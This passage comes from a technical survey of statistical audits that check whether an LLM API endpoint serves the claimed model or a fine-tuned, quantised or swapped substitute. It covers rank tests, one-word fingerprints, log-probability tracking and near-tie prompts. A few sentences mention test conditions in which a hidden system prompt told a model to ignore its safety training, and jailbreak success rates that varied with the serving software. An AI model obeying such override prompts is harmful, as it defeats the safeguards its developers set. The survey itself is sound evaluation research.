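In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller changes. They made 58 variants of each of five open models, using fine-tuning, LoRA, random noise and the removal of some weights. The fine-tuning ran for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. They scored each method by how often an audit of a changed model produced a larger statistic than an audit of the unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The Hamming test scored 0.67 with ten answers to each of 25 prompts.

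Comparing accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions did better, at 0.88, but used about seven times as many input tokens. Tracking token probabilities did better still. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with any of the methods. These averages include changes much smaller than a provider would make on purpose, but they suggest that comparing 250 sampled answers often can't detect a few dozen small training steps.

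### Ranking each answer against the reference copy

A provider might notice an auditor who sends the same prompt ten times. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) present a method that uses ordinary user questions and sends each one to the endpoint only once. It compensates by drawing many answers from the reference copy, and it also needs that copy's token probabilities. The auditor therefore needs a model whose weights are public, but needs only text from the endpoint.

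The method first scores each answer. For each token in the answer, the reference copy ranks the whole vocabulary by probability, and the auditor looks up the rank of the token that actually appears. The score, called the *log-rank*, is the average of the logarithms of these ranks. An answer whose four tokens ranked 1, 1, 3 and 1 has a score of (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0)/4, or about 0.27. Less predictable answers have higher scores. Zhu, Ye and colleagues compared this score with four alternatives, including the log-likelihood of the answer, and found that the log-rank separated models best.

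The auditor then works out where the endpoint's answer falls among the reference copy's answers to the same prompt. For prompt i, with m reference answers, the percentile is

rᵢ = (number of lower reference scores + Uᵢ × number of equal reference scores) / m

where Uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 70 of 100 reference scores are lower, 4 are equal and Uᵢ is 0.5, the percentile is 0.72.

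If the endpoint serves the claimed model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the reference answers, so over many prompts the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A derivative whose answers tend to surprise the reference copy will have too many high percentiles, and a more predictable one will have too many low ones. The *Cramér-von Mises statistic* measures the unevenness. With the n percentiles sorted from lowest to highest, it is

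ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

The fraction (2i − 1)/(2n) is where the i-th percentile would fall if the percentiles were evenly spaced. For four prompts these positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Percentiles of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give ω² = 0.38, compared with 0.02 for even spacing. The auditor needs an ω² of roughly 0.45 to reject the null at the 5% level, so these four results are not enough, even though every percentile is above 0.5.

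Zhu, Ye and colleagues also analysed how many prompts the method needs under the idealised assumption that token probabilities follow a power law. If a derivative slightly shifts the exponent, the number of prompts needed to detect it grows with the inverse square of the shift, as it does for the best possible test. But the method discards information, because two answers with quite different meanings get the same score if their tokens are equally predictable under the reference copy. A derivative could therefore change its answers without changing the distribution of scores.

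### The rank test on fine-tuned models

The researchers fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, each on two datasets. Alpaca contains harmless instructions with model answers, and BeaverTails contains answers to harmful questions. Each of the four runs used 500 samples, LoRA adapters of rank 64, and a learning rate of 0.0001. With batches of 32, one pass through the data takes about 16 steps, and all five take about 80.

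The researchers gave each method 100 answers from the endpoint, each up to 30 tokens long and sampled at temperature 0.5. The rank test used one answer to each of 100 prompts and compared each answer with 100 from the reference copy, 10,000 in total. The MMD test used ten answers to each of ten prompts. A third method, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, used the same scores as the rank test but compared the two pools of scores without ranking each answer among others to the same prompt. The false-alarm rate was 5% throughout, and they estimated power from 500 repeated audits.

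Their summary measure allows for a provider that sends only some requests to the derivative. They calculated the test's power at each share of requests sent to the derivative, from none to all, and took the area under the resulting curve. An area near 1 means the test detects even occasional use of the derivative, while false alarms alone would give an area of 0.05.

The rank test had a larger area than both other methods for both models, both datasets and every stage of training. It detected a change within the first pass through the data, after at most about 16 steps. All three methods improved as training went on. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them. For comparison, in other experiments the rank test's area was 0.86–0.90 when a hidden system prompt told the model to ignore its safety training, 0.39–0.64 for 4-bit copies and 0.05–0.13 for 8-bit copies.

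This is the most direct evidence that text can reveal a derivative with the same architecture as its base model, since an adapter leaves that architecture unchanged once the provider merges it. Differences in training may explain why detection came early here, while Chauvin and colleagues had difficulty with LoRA. Sixteen steps of 32 samples use as many samples in total as the longest run in their benchmark.

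The comparison with MMD somewhat favours the rank test. Gao and colleagues found that the MMD test gains power as the number of prompts rises, and here it had ten prompts instead of 25. The rank test also used 10,000 reference answers and the reference copy's probabilities. But the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test had the same extra information and still did worse than the rank test, so the ranking itself seems to help. An auditor who pays for the endpoint's answers but runs the reference copy locally would probably accept the extra computation in exchange for a more powerful test.

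The two methods also respond differently to trivial changes in formatting. When Zhu, Ye and colleagues tested Mistral on Hugging Face's commercial service, MMD flagged it in every audit and the rank test flagged it in 19%. The service was omitting the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position and disrupted the matches. After the researchers restored the space, MMD's rate fell to 21%.

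### Fingerprints from one-word answers

An auditor can reduce the cost much further by asking for only one word. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and different models favor different answers. When Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models for a random number between 1 and 100, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 trials, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. With so few possible answers, a few dozen trials give a usable estimate of the whole distribution.

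Bruckner put ten such requests, including a random colour, a favourite number and a coin flip, to 165 models in four languages. The study measures the difference between two answer distributions P and Q with the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares each of them with their average M:

JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

D(P‖M) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from M, measured in bits, so the result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. The distance between two models is the average result over all 40 combinations of request and language.

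Two halves of the same model's answers had a median distance of 0.140, much of it sampling noise, while different models had a median distance of 0.463. At the threshold where the false-alarm rate and the miss rate are equal, both were 7.3%. Using only eight of the 40 combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, raised the error rate to 10.6%. The whole survey cost less than $35.

These error rates describe swaps between any two of the 165 models, most of which are not closely related. Bruckner did not compare a fine-tuned model with its own base. The closest case is Cogito v2.1, which the company Deep Cogito trained from DeepSeek-V3's base model and kept at 671 billion parameters. Its distance from three DeepSeek models was between 0.268 and 0.308, about twice the median distance between halves of one model's samples, so the training clearly changed its output.

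It is less clear whether an auditor could act on this. Bruckner also compared deployments of the same model by different providers and found a median distance of 0.227. Ten of the 34 provider pairs were further apart than Cogito was from the DeepSeek models. A threshold strict enough to catch Cogito served under DeepSeek's name would flag those ten pairs too. Some of those pairs may involve real substitutions, but differences in serving software or precision could also explain the distances.

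The opposite problem arose with Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model. Its distance from an open Qwen model with 235 billion parameters was 0.141, about what Bruckner found between two halves of one model's answers. The two endpoints may run the same weights, or Palmyra may be a derivative whose fine-tuning didn't change these one-word habits, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. Heavy further training can also make a derivative look unlike its base. Nvidia derived a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Llama 3.3, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama.

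A more recent method of this kind provides a p-value for each audit. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each, which costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the endpoint's counts with 1,000 stored answers from the reference. They then combine the five p-values with

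T = (1/5) Σⱼ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

and convert T back into a single p-value. The tangent becomes very large as pⱼ approaches zero, so one revealing question can outweigh several uninformative ones. If one question gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005. This suits fine-tuned models, which may differ from their base on only some questions.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 current models. For the four claimed models they analysed in detail, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct with 250 answers. The pairs included successive releases, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which may well share an architecture, but the benchmark records only each model's family, developer and price, not its architecture. None of the pairs is a controlled comparison of a base model with a lightly fine-tuned copy.

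A low p-value doesn't identify the cause either. A hidden system prompt, a search tool or a different model could change the counts. To identify a substitute, Miao and colleagues calculate how probable the endpoint's answers would be under each model in a stored list and choose the best match. This is close to the likelihood comparison in the best possible test, and it works well in simulations when the substitute is on the list. A private fine-tune would not be on the list, so the best match could be its base model, as with the timing classifier.

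### Trained text classifiers

An auditor can also train a classifier to recognise a model's style instead of comparing distributions. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which such classifiers identified the source of a text about 98% of the time when the models were different, and about 80% of the time when they were larger and smaller models from the same series. Models' styles evidently differ enough that a classifier can often identify the source from a single answer.

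The same approach could not distinguish quantised copies from the originals. Cai and colleagues took four models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters and made two 8-bit versions of each. For each version, they trained classifiers on 10,000 answers and tested them on 1,000 more, using four language encoders (models that turn text into a list of numbers for the classifier). Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, consistent with guessing on test sets of this size.

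The divergence D helps to explain this result. When a classifier judges one answer at a time, and half the answers come from each model, its accuracy can be at most

½ + ½√(D/2)

which is 53.5% for a D of 0.01 nats. The best possible test could still separate the same two models with about 540 answers, because it adds up the weak evidence from each. Near-chance accuracy on single answers therefore doesn't prove that two models are indistinguishable. A classifier that was right 53% of the time would be enough for an auditor who pooled its verdicts on about 750 answers. At 50%, pooling gains nothing.

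Cai and colleagues tested classifiers only on quantised copies. A classifier might do much better on a fine-tuned copy, because fine-tuning can change tone, length and willingness to answer far more than rounding the weights does. But training a classifier takes thousands of answers that the auditor knows came from the fine-tuned or distilled model. The auditor can collect these from a published model such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but not from a fine-tune that only the provider has.

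## Tracking token probabilities and near-tied answers

Comparing two models by their sampled text is inefficient, because each answer is only one draw from the model's probabilities. Some endpoints also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position, usually as natural logarithms, or *log-probabilities*. An auditor who records these can detect much smaller changes in the weights with far fewer requests. If an endpoint returns only text, the auditor can look for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely, because even a slight change to the model can shift its answers toward one of them.

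### What a returned probability adds

Suppose a model begins its answer with "yes" with probability 0.500, and light fine-tuning raises this to 0.505. An auditor who sees only text has to estimate the probability from the share of answers that begin with "yes". The divergence D between the two models is 0.00005 nats per answer. The auditor needs about 108,000 answers to keep both error rates at 5%, according to the fuller formula for the best possible test.

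An endpoint that returns log-probabilities would give −0.693 before the fine-tuning and −0.683 after it. If it always returned the same number for the same prompt, one request would be enough. In practice the numbers vary slightly from one request to the next. If the auditor already knows the old average precisely, the number of new requests needed is

n ≈ (a + b)² × (noise / change)²

where a and b are the same cut-offs as before and the noise is the standard deviation of the readings. With noise of 0.01, about as large as the change itself, the auditor needs 11 requests. The randomness of sampling no longer matters, because the endpoint returns the same log-probability for "yes" whether or not it happens to pick that word. Each reply also covers several tokens, and fine-tuning usually shifts all of them.

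### Log-probability tracking

Chauvin and colleagues built a monitoring method on this idea. They send an endpoint the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, together with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Other researchers use likelihoods to look for a model's descendants, but here the auditor compares two sets of readings, typically from the same endpoint at different times. The auditor averages each token's log-probability within each set and calculates

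S = (1/m) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the two averages for token i, and m is the number of different tokens that appear in either set. If three tokens' averages move by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, S is 0.02.

A token near the bottom of the list may appear in some replies but not others. When a reply omits the token, its log-probability can't be higher than the lowest one listed in that reply, so the researchers use that lowest value.

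The readings are noisy even when nobody has changed the model. When the researchers sent "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, each token's log-probability fluctuated around a steady average. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect how the arithmetic is rounded. Successive requests may also reach different GPUs. The method therefore treats each reading as a random draw and obtains a p-value from a permutation test, as Gao and colleagues do with text. Ten readings from each of the two periods being compared can be split into two equal groups in 92,378 ways, so even a few requests can give strong evidence. A long spell of unusual traffic could still look like a change, because all the readings from that period would shift together.

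The choice of prompt hardly matters. Among 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, the longest did only about one percentage point better than "x". At GPT-4.1's prices, sending "x" once an hour costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the Hamming test's 25 prompts and $332 for the 100 algebra questions. These costs are for one answer per prompt each hour, so an auditor on this budget needs ten hours to collect ten readings.

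### Results for fine-tuning, LoRA and other edits

*TinyChange*, the researchers' benchmark of small changes, on which the Hamming test did poorly, starts from five original models: Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 3 1B, Phi-3 Mini, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each variant keeps its original's architecture, and the size of the change doubles from one variant to the next. The fine-tuning data consists of real conversations with GPT-4, which resemble what the models already write, so the changes are hard to detect.

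| Change to the weights | Range | Variants per model | Result for log-probability tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 to 512 steps | 10 | Detects a single step |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1 to 512 steps | 10 | Difficult, with no clear advantage over other methods |
| Setting weights to zero, smallest first or at random | 0.1% to 100% of weights | 22 | Detects the removal of 0.1% |
| Adding random noise to every weight | Standard deviation of 0.00003 to 1 | 16 | Clearly better than other methods |

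Log-probability tracking had an average *AUC* (area under the ROC curve) of 0.915, compared with 0.88 for the algebra questions and 0.67 for the Hamming test. The first two scores have overlapping 95% confidence intervals, so the average lead over the algebra questions is uncertain. The difference in sensitivity is clearer when weights are removed. The Hamming test reached an AUC of 0.9 only when half the weights were missing, while the algebra questions reached it with about 6% missing.

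The weak results for LoRA matter because providers often use adapters. Chauvin and colleagues found that one step of full fine-tuning moved the weights of Qwen 2.5 0.5B by 0.000013, while LoRA took 256 steps to move them about as far. They attribute the difference to the adapter's low rank, which limits the directions in which the weights can move.

The training settings probably contributed too. An adapter's matrix B starts at zero, so the product BA stays tiny until B grows. The benchmark used a learning rate of 0.000001. Zhu, Ye and colleagues used a rate a hundred times higher, and their rank test detected the adapters within about 16 steps. TinyChange therefore shows that a barely trained adapter is hard to detect, but a provider who fine-tunes a model for some purpose would normally train the adapter much further.

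The researchers also tracked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each day's hourly readings with the previous day's and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with public weights. None of the four providers they contacted confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

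To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the listed tokens' probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average. These thresholds made the field survey much less sensitive than the benchmark, so it would probably have missed a derivative with only a few steps of training.

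### Which providers return log-probabilities

Closed models increasingly withhold these numbers. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what the main American developers' services return:

| Model | Log-probabilities | Maximum tokens listed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Yes | 20 |
| OpenAI o1 and GPT-5 | No | – |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | In some configurations | 5 |
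| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 20 |
| Google Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | No | – |
| Anthropic Claude, all versions | No | – |

According to *LLMbench* (2026), Gemini 2.0 and later models return usable log-probabilities. Hsiao's list is more recent and covers each version separately, so it is the better guide to Gemini 3.

Access to an open model's log-probabilities depends on who serves the model. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues requested log-probabilities from 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and 164 (23%) returned them. These included all the available xAI models and some endpoints for Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and Mistral models. For *Ventor-QTest* (2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues obtained log-probabilities in August 2026 from DeepSeek's own service and from two other providers of a DeepSeek model, StreamLake and DigitalOcean.

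Providers can also restrict one-token requests. In September 2025, requests to GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, although OpenAI's own service had no such minimum. Hourly tracking would then cost about $1.70 a year instead of $0.14, which is still cheap. A more basic weakness is that the provider supplies the token probabilities and could return stored values from the old model.

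### Why near-tied answers are sensitive

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, present a method that needs only text, Black-Box Border Input Tracking or *B3IT*. A *border input* is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie, or very nearly tie, for the highest score. For two tokens whose scores differ by g, the probability of the first at temperature T is

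p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers in the earlier example, the fine-tuning raises g from 0 to 0.02. At temperature 1 this moves the probability of "yes" from 50% to only 50.5%. A lower temperature magnifies the same change:

| Temperature | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Answers needed for 5% error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5% | About 108,000 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 55.0% | About 1,100 |
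| 0.01 | 50% | 88.1% | About 13 |

This works only near a tie. If "yes" started 2 points ahead, the model would essentially always answer "yes" at a temperature of 0.01, and raising the lead to 2.02 would have no visible effect.

Chauvin and colleagues derive the general rule from a signal-to-noise ratio. Let h be the small change in the weights and J the *Jacobian*, a matrix that contains the rate at which each token's score changes with each weight. Jh is then the resulting change in the scores. The *Fisher information* of the output distribution measures how precisely sampled tokens reveal its probabilities, so it accounts for the sampling noise. For a model that ends in a softmax, the combination of the two simplifies to

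SNR² = (1/T²) hᵀJᵀΣJh, with Σ = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where p is the list of token probabilities. The number of answers needed is roughly (a + b)²/SNR².

With only two tokens, the formula reduces to

SNR² = p(1 − p)(Δg)²/T²

where Δg is the change in the gap between their scores. At an exact tie, p(1 − p) is always a quarter, so SNR² rises without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Away from a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, which more than cancels the factor 1/T², and SNR² goes to zero. The researchers prove that the same split holds for any number of tokens and almost every direction of change in the weights. An auditor therefore doesn't need to know the Jacobian or guess what the provider has trained the model to do.

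Exact ties almost always happen because computers store scores with limited precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, scores between 16 and 32 can only be multiples of 0.125, so different tokens' scores can easily round to the same value. Noise from batching then helps determine which token ranks first. This is probably why an endpoint can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software should always choose the highest-scoring token.

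### Finding border inputs and tracking them

To find border inputs for B3IT, the auditor sends very short prompts, most of them a single token, three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Three attempts will reveal an evenly tied prompt 75% of the time. The researchers calculate that a fourth attempt is worthwhile only if more than three quarters of the candidates are border inputs. In tests on nine open models, far fewer qualified, between 105 and 1,182 of every 20,000 prompts.

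The auditor then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record how often each answer appears. Later checks send five prompts three times each, which gives 15 one-token answers. For each prompt, the *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each answer. If a prompt used to produce two answers equally often and now produces only one of them, the distance is 0.5.

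One prompt is weak evidence, because an unchanged model will give the same answer all three times to a 50–50 prompt in a quarter of checks. It would do so on all five prompts in only about 0.1% of checks, so the method averages the distances over the prompts.

Many commercial endpoints have border inputs, but not all do. The researchers searched 131 of the cheaper endpoints on OpenRouter, which served 78 models from 34 providers. With 1,000 candidate prompts, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts raised this to 76%, and paying for extra reasoning tokens on models that required them raised it to 78%. About 69% had the five border inputs that the method prefers. Amazon hid the reasoning text on two endpoints for OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, so the researchers couldn't see the first token.

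B3IT averaged an AUC of 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The next-best text-only method, the Hamming test at temperature zero, scored 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Log-probability tracking did slightly better than B3IT. B3IT's $2.20 covers 15 answers an hour, and ten log-probability readings an hour would cost about $1.40 a year, so the two methods cost about the same when an endpoint supports both.

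After a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was still 0.87. An AUC covers all thresholds, so it doesn't give the power of any one test. If the statistic were normally distributed with the same spread whether or not the model had changed, an AUC of 0.87 would correspond to a power of about 48% at a 5% false-alarm rate. One check would then miss the change about half the time, but an auditor who repeats the check every hour has many more chances to detect it.

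In a 23-day trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily and found eight lasting changes. One occurred when Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to the larger Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on 29 January 2026, according to its public changelog. Two others affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had begun redirecting requests for that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and the researchers suggest that the other two providers may have made a similar swap. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the same structure and therefore the same size as the earlier model, so hardware readings would likely miss such a swap.

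### Detecting a change and verifying identity

In ordinary monitoring, both methods compare an endpoint with its own earlier readings, whereas an identity test compares it with the claimed model. If a provider serves a fine-tuned copy under the name Llama-3.1-8B from the first day, the first reading comes from that copy, every later reading matches it, and the monitoring never raises an alarm.

An alarm doesn't prove that the provider has replaced the model, either. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors endpoints by comparing short answers to a fixed set of prompts over time. In December 2025, the system flagged an endpoint run by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In Chauvin and colleagues' survey, one endpoint's tokens changed while their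 probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

Either method can help verify a model's identity if the baseline comes from a trusted copy of the claimed model. The copy needs the same prompt formatting, hidden instructions and numerical precision as the endpoint, and ideally the same serving software and hardware, since these also shift the probabilities. The copy's log-probabilities are fairly easy to compare with the endpoint's, although the auditor has to allow for shifts caused by any remaining differences in setup.

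Border inputs transfer less well. Chauvin and colleagues found that the odds of a prompt being a border input were 2.4 times as high if it was one for the same model at another provider. For different models the ratio was 1.07, which is close to no relationship. Border inputs therefore give some information about a model's identity, but many will fail to transfer even between honest providers, because a difference in rounding can break a near-tie. Leshin and colleagues point out that an auditor may also have to search for new border inputs after every change.

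In August 2026, Wu and colleagues compared services offering the model DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 with a trusted reference, DeepSeek's own service. They requested the 20 highest token probabilities from the reference for each of 12 prompts that called for a random choice among a few digits. They then sent each prompt 50 times to seven services, including DeepSeek's own as a control, and counted the digits returned. Only the reference has to supply probabilities, so the method also works on endpoints that return only text. The 600 one-token answers for each service would cost about a third of a cent at DeepSeek's prices.

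The control passed, with a p-value of 0.515. All six third-party services failed, with p-values of 0.00035 after correction for multiple tests. Their estimated divergences from the reference ranged from 0.12 to 0.57 nats per answer, thousands of times larger than in the 0.500-to-0.505 example. DeepInfra, which openly serves the model at 8-bit precision, had the lowest estimated divergence.

These failures could have several causes. A provider would fail the test if it still served DeepSeek's earlier preview of V4 Flash, which has the same architecture and size as the 0731 release but lacks its additional training. A provider might also fail if it served the right weights at lower precision or with different software. Because the only control came from the same service as the reference, the experiment didn't measure how often an honest provider with its own hardware and software would fail.

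## Honest serving differences, mixed traffic and rarely triggered changes

A test can show that an endpoint's answers differ from a reference copy's without showing that the provider has changed the model. Providers that serve exactly the weights they advertise still choose their own numerical precision, GPU routines, batching, temperature, penalties and system prompts, and each choice can shift the answers. Before accusing a provider of substitution, an auditor has to rule out these honest explanations, which takes more evidence than detecting a difference. Some substitutions also leave little evidence, because the provider uses the other model for only a few requests or because the two models answer only a few prompts differently.

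### How much the serving software matters

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on five popular serving programs and, as a reference, on Hugging Face's Transformers library. They kept the weights, prompts, GPU and 16-bit precision the same, processed one request at a time and set the temperature to zero, so any remaining difference had to come from the software.

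The largest gap involved DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model. On the reference software it solved 78.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics questions. On Ollama, a program for running models locally, it solved 61.9%, and its answers differed from those it gave on the reference software for 27% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 84.2% on the reference software to 74.3% on Ollama. Light fine-tuning could easily change fewer answers than switching to Ollama did.

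Pape and colleagues traced the differences by switching off one feature at a time. The table gives the largest changes in accuracy they report for each cause, on GSM8K or on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

| Cause | Largest change in accuracy | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Default repetition penalty of 1.1 | 11.7 points | GSM8K |
| Extra start-of-text token added to the prompt | 8.3 points | GSM8K |
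| Reusing stored work from earlier prompts (prefix caching) | 3.5 points | GPQA |
| Choosing arbitrarily between tokens with equal scores | 3.5 points | GPQA |
| Replaying a recorded sequence of GPU operations | 1.5 points | GPQA |

The first two causes are hidden defaults, which an auditor can reproduce once they are known. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that already appear in the text, which harms mathematical solutions because they have to repeat numbers. The other three causes come from rounding and tie-breaking and are harder to reproduce. Their effects are also smaller than they look, since 3.5 points on GPQA is a net change of seven answers, and none of the three consistently raised or lowered accuracy.

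Token probabilities moved less than accuracy did. For most programs, the top token's log-probability stayed within about 0.01 of the reference's until the two texts diverged. But the light fine-tuning in the earlier example also shifted a log-probability by about 0.01, when it raised the probability of "yes" from 0.500 to 0.505. An auditor who saw that shift on a single prompt could not tell whether new weights or new software had caused it.

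The software also affected how vulnerable the DeepSeek distil was to prompts designed to defeat its safety training. The rate varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs, which an auditor might easily blame on fine-tuning. The differences in accuracy persisted at a temperature of 0.7 and on another type of GPU. Commercial providers process many requests together and change their hardware and software over time, so their answers probably vary more than those in these experiments.

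### Testing against a set of honest configurations

If an auditor accepts all these ways of serving a model, the null hypothesis becomes composite. Let C be the set of legitimate configurations, and let P_c be the claimed model's distribution of answers under configuration c. The null is that

Q = P_c for some c in C

where Q is again the endpoint's distribution. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the auditor has to set a threshold that no more than 5% of audits would exceed under any configuration in C, including the one that looks most suspicious.

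This makes derivatives harder to detect, because the test has to distinguish the derivative from the honest configuration that most resembles it. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the best possible test needed about 265 answers to distinguish the derivative's 60% from the claimed model's 50%. Suppose honest configurations of the claimed model answer "yes" between 45% and 57% of the time. The test now has to distinguish 60% from 57%, which takes about 2,900 answers. A derivative that answered "yes" 55% of the time would be undetectable with this question, however often the auditor asked it.

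A provider can honestly apply a penalty that changes a model's output far more than light fine-tuning might. A *presence penalty* subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared in the answer. If two tokens are tied at 50% and only one has already appeared, a penalty of 1.5 at temperature 1 lowers that token's probability to 18%. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, recommends this penalty for its Qwen3.8-27B model when users turn off its reasoning mode, so a customer could hardly call a provider dishonest for using it.

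The auditor also has to decide what belongs in C. A system prompt can change a model's tone or which requests it refuses, much as fine-tuning can. If C included every possible system prompt, almost every derivative would pass the test, but if it included only the auditor's own configuration, many honest providers would fail.

### How API-TAIL scores an answer

*API-TAIL*, from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this composite null. The test needs only text from the endpoint, but the auditor must have the claimed model's weights to calculate how probable each returned token was. It relies on the fact that honest settings tend to shift all the answers together, while partial substitution adds some answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write.

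The first step measures how unusual each answer is. A token's *surprisal* is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. For an answer with L tokens, the score at temperature T is

z(T) = Σₜ [sₜ(T) − Hₜ(T)] / √(Σₜ σₜ²(T)), summed over t = 1 to L

where sₜ is the surprisal of the token in position t. Hₜ is the average surprisal of tokens that the claimed model would sample there, and σₜ² is the variance. Subtracting the average matters because some positions allow many reasonable tokens, and an unlikely token is less remarkable there.

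In the earlier example, three tokens had probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Their surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41 nats, with a probability-weighted average of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.65. If all 16 positions in an answer had these probabilities, the claimed model's total surprisal would average 13.3 nats with a standard deviation of 2.6. An answer that used the most likely token six times, the second most likely four times and the least likely six times would have a total of 22.5 nats. Its z is (22.5 − 13.3)/2.6, or about 3.5.

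The second step estimates the temperature. The auditor tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the answers' z scores closest to zero. If the provider has lowered the temperature, every answer will be less surprising than expected, and a lower T corrects for this. This adjustment also absorbs part of the effect of penalties and system prompts. It can't make a substitute's strangest answers look normal, because they contain tokens that the claimed model would rarely choose at any ordinary temperature.

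The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3. If z followed a normal distribution exactly, 200 honest answers would include 0.27 of these on average. Real settings produce more, so the auditor generates answers from the trusted copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates many honest audits of each. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that only 5% of the simulated audits exceed. The highest of these counts is the threshold, and an endpoint fails if its own count exceeds it.

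For 200 answers, the thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 depending on the model and the type of request. If the threshold is 7 and a provider sends 10% of requests to a substitute, about 20 answers come from the substitute, and the endpoint fails only when at least eight of the 200 score above 3. If none of the claimed model's own answers score that high, about 40% of the substitute's answers must, which is a high rate for a close relative of the claimed model.

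The test may also work poorly when a provider uses a derivative for every request. A uniform change could look like an unusual temperature, and the second step would remove some of that change. The researchers tested substitution rates of 5%, 10% and 25%, so they did not measure the test's power against complete replacement.

### False alarms on real endpoints

The researchers applied the test to 26 endpoints that they classified as ordinary and honest. Seventeen served Qwen3.8-27B, and nine served Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. They used two types of request. Short requests had answers of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature of 0.5, while typical user requests had answers of up to 400 tokens with the provider's default sampling. For each endpoint and request type, they simulated 4,000 audits, each drawing 200 of the endpoint's real answers.

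The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, for a Gemma endpoint with long answers. This is above the 5% used in calibration, probably because the provider's settings didn't exactly match any in the pool, but below the researchers' limit of 10%. All but three endpoints stayed below 1% for both types of request. The researchers judged whether providers were honest from their published information and a short check that the endpoint applied the temperature setting, so they couldn't be sure which weights any provider was running.

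Leaving penalties out of the pool raised the false-alarm rate for the developer's own Qwen3.8-27B endpoint from 3.5% to 26.9% on short answers. An earlier study by the same researchers had found that this endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, the value Qwen recommends. An auditor who overlooked this setting could have accused the developer of substituting another model for its own.

The researchers analysed ten other endpoints separately because of unusual serving choices. One, which openly adds its own system prompt, failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Endpoints that used 4-bit floating-point weights passed nearly every audit with short answers. With long answers, the Qwen endpoints still passed, but the Gemma endpoints failed between 2% and 53% of audits. Several Gemma endpoints also ignored the requested temperature, so low precision may not be the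 only cause of the failures.

### Serving Qwen3.6 as Qwen3.8

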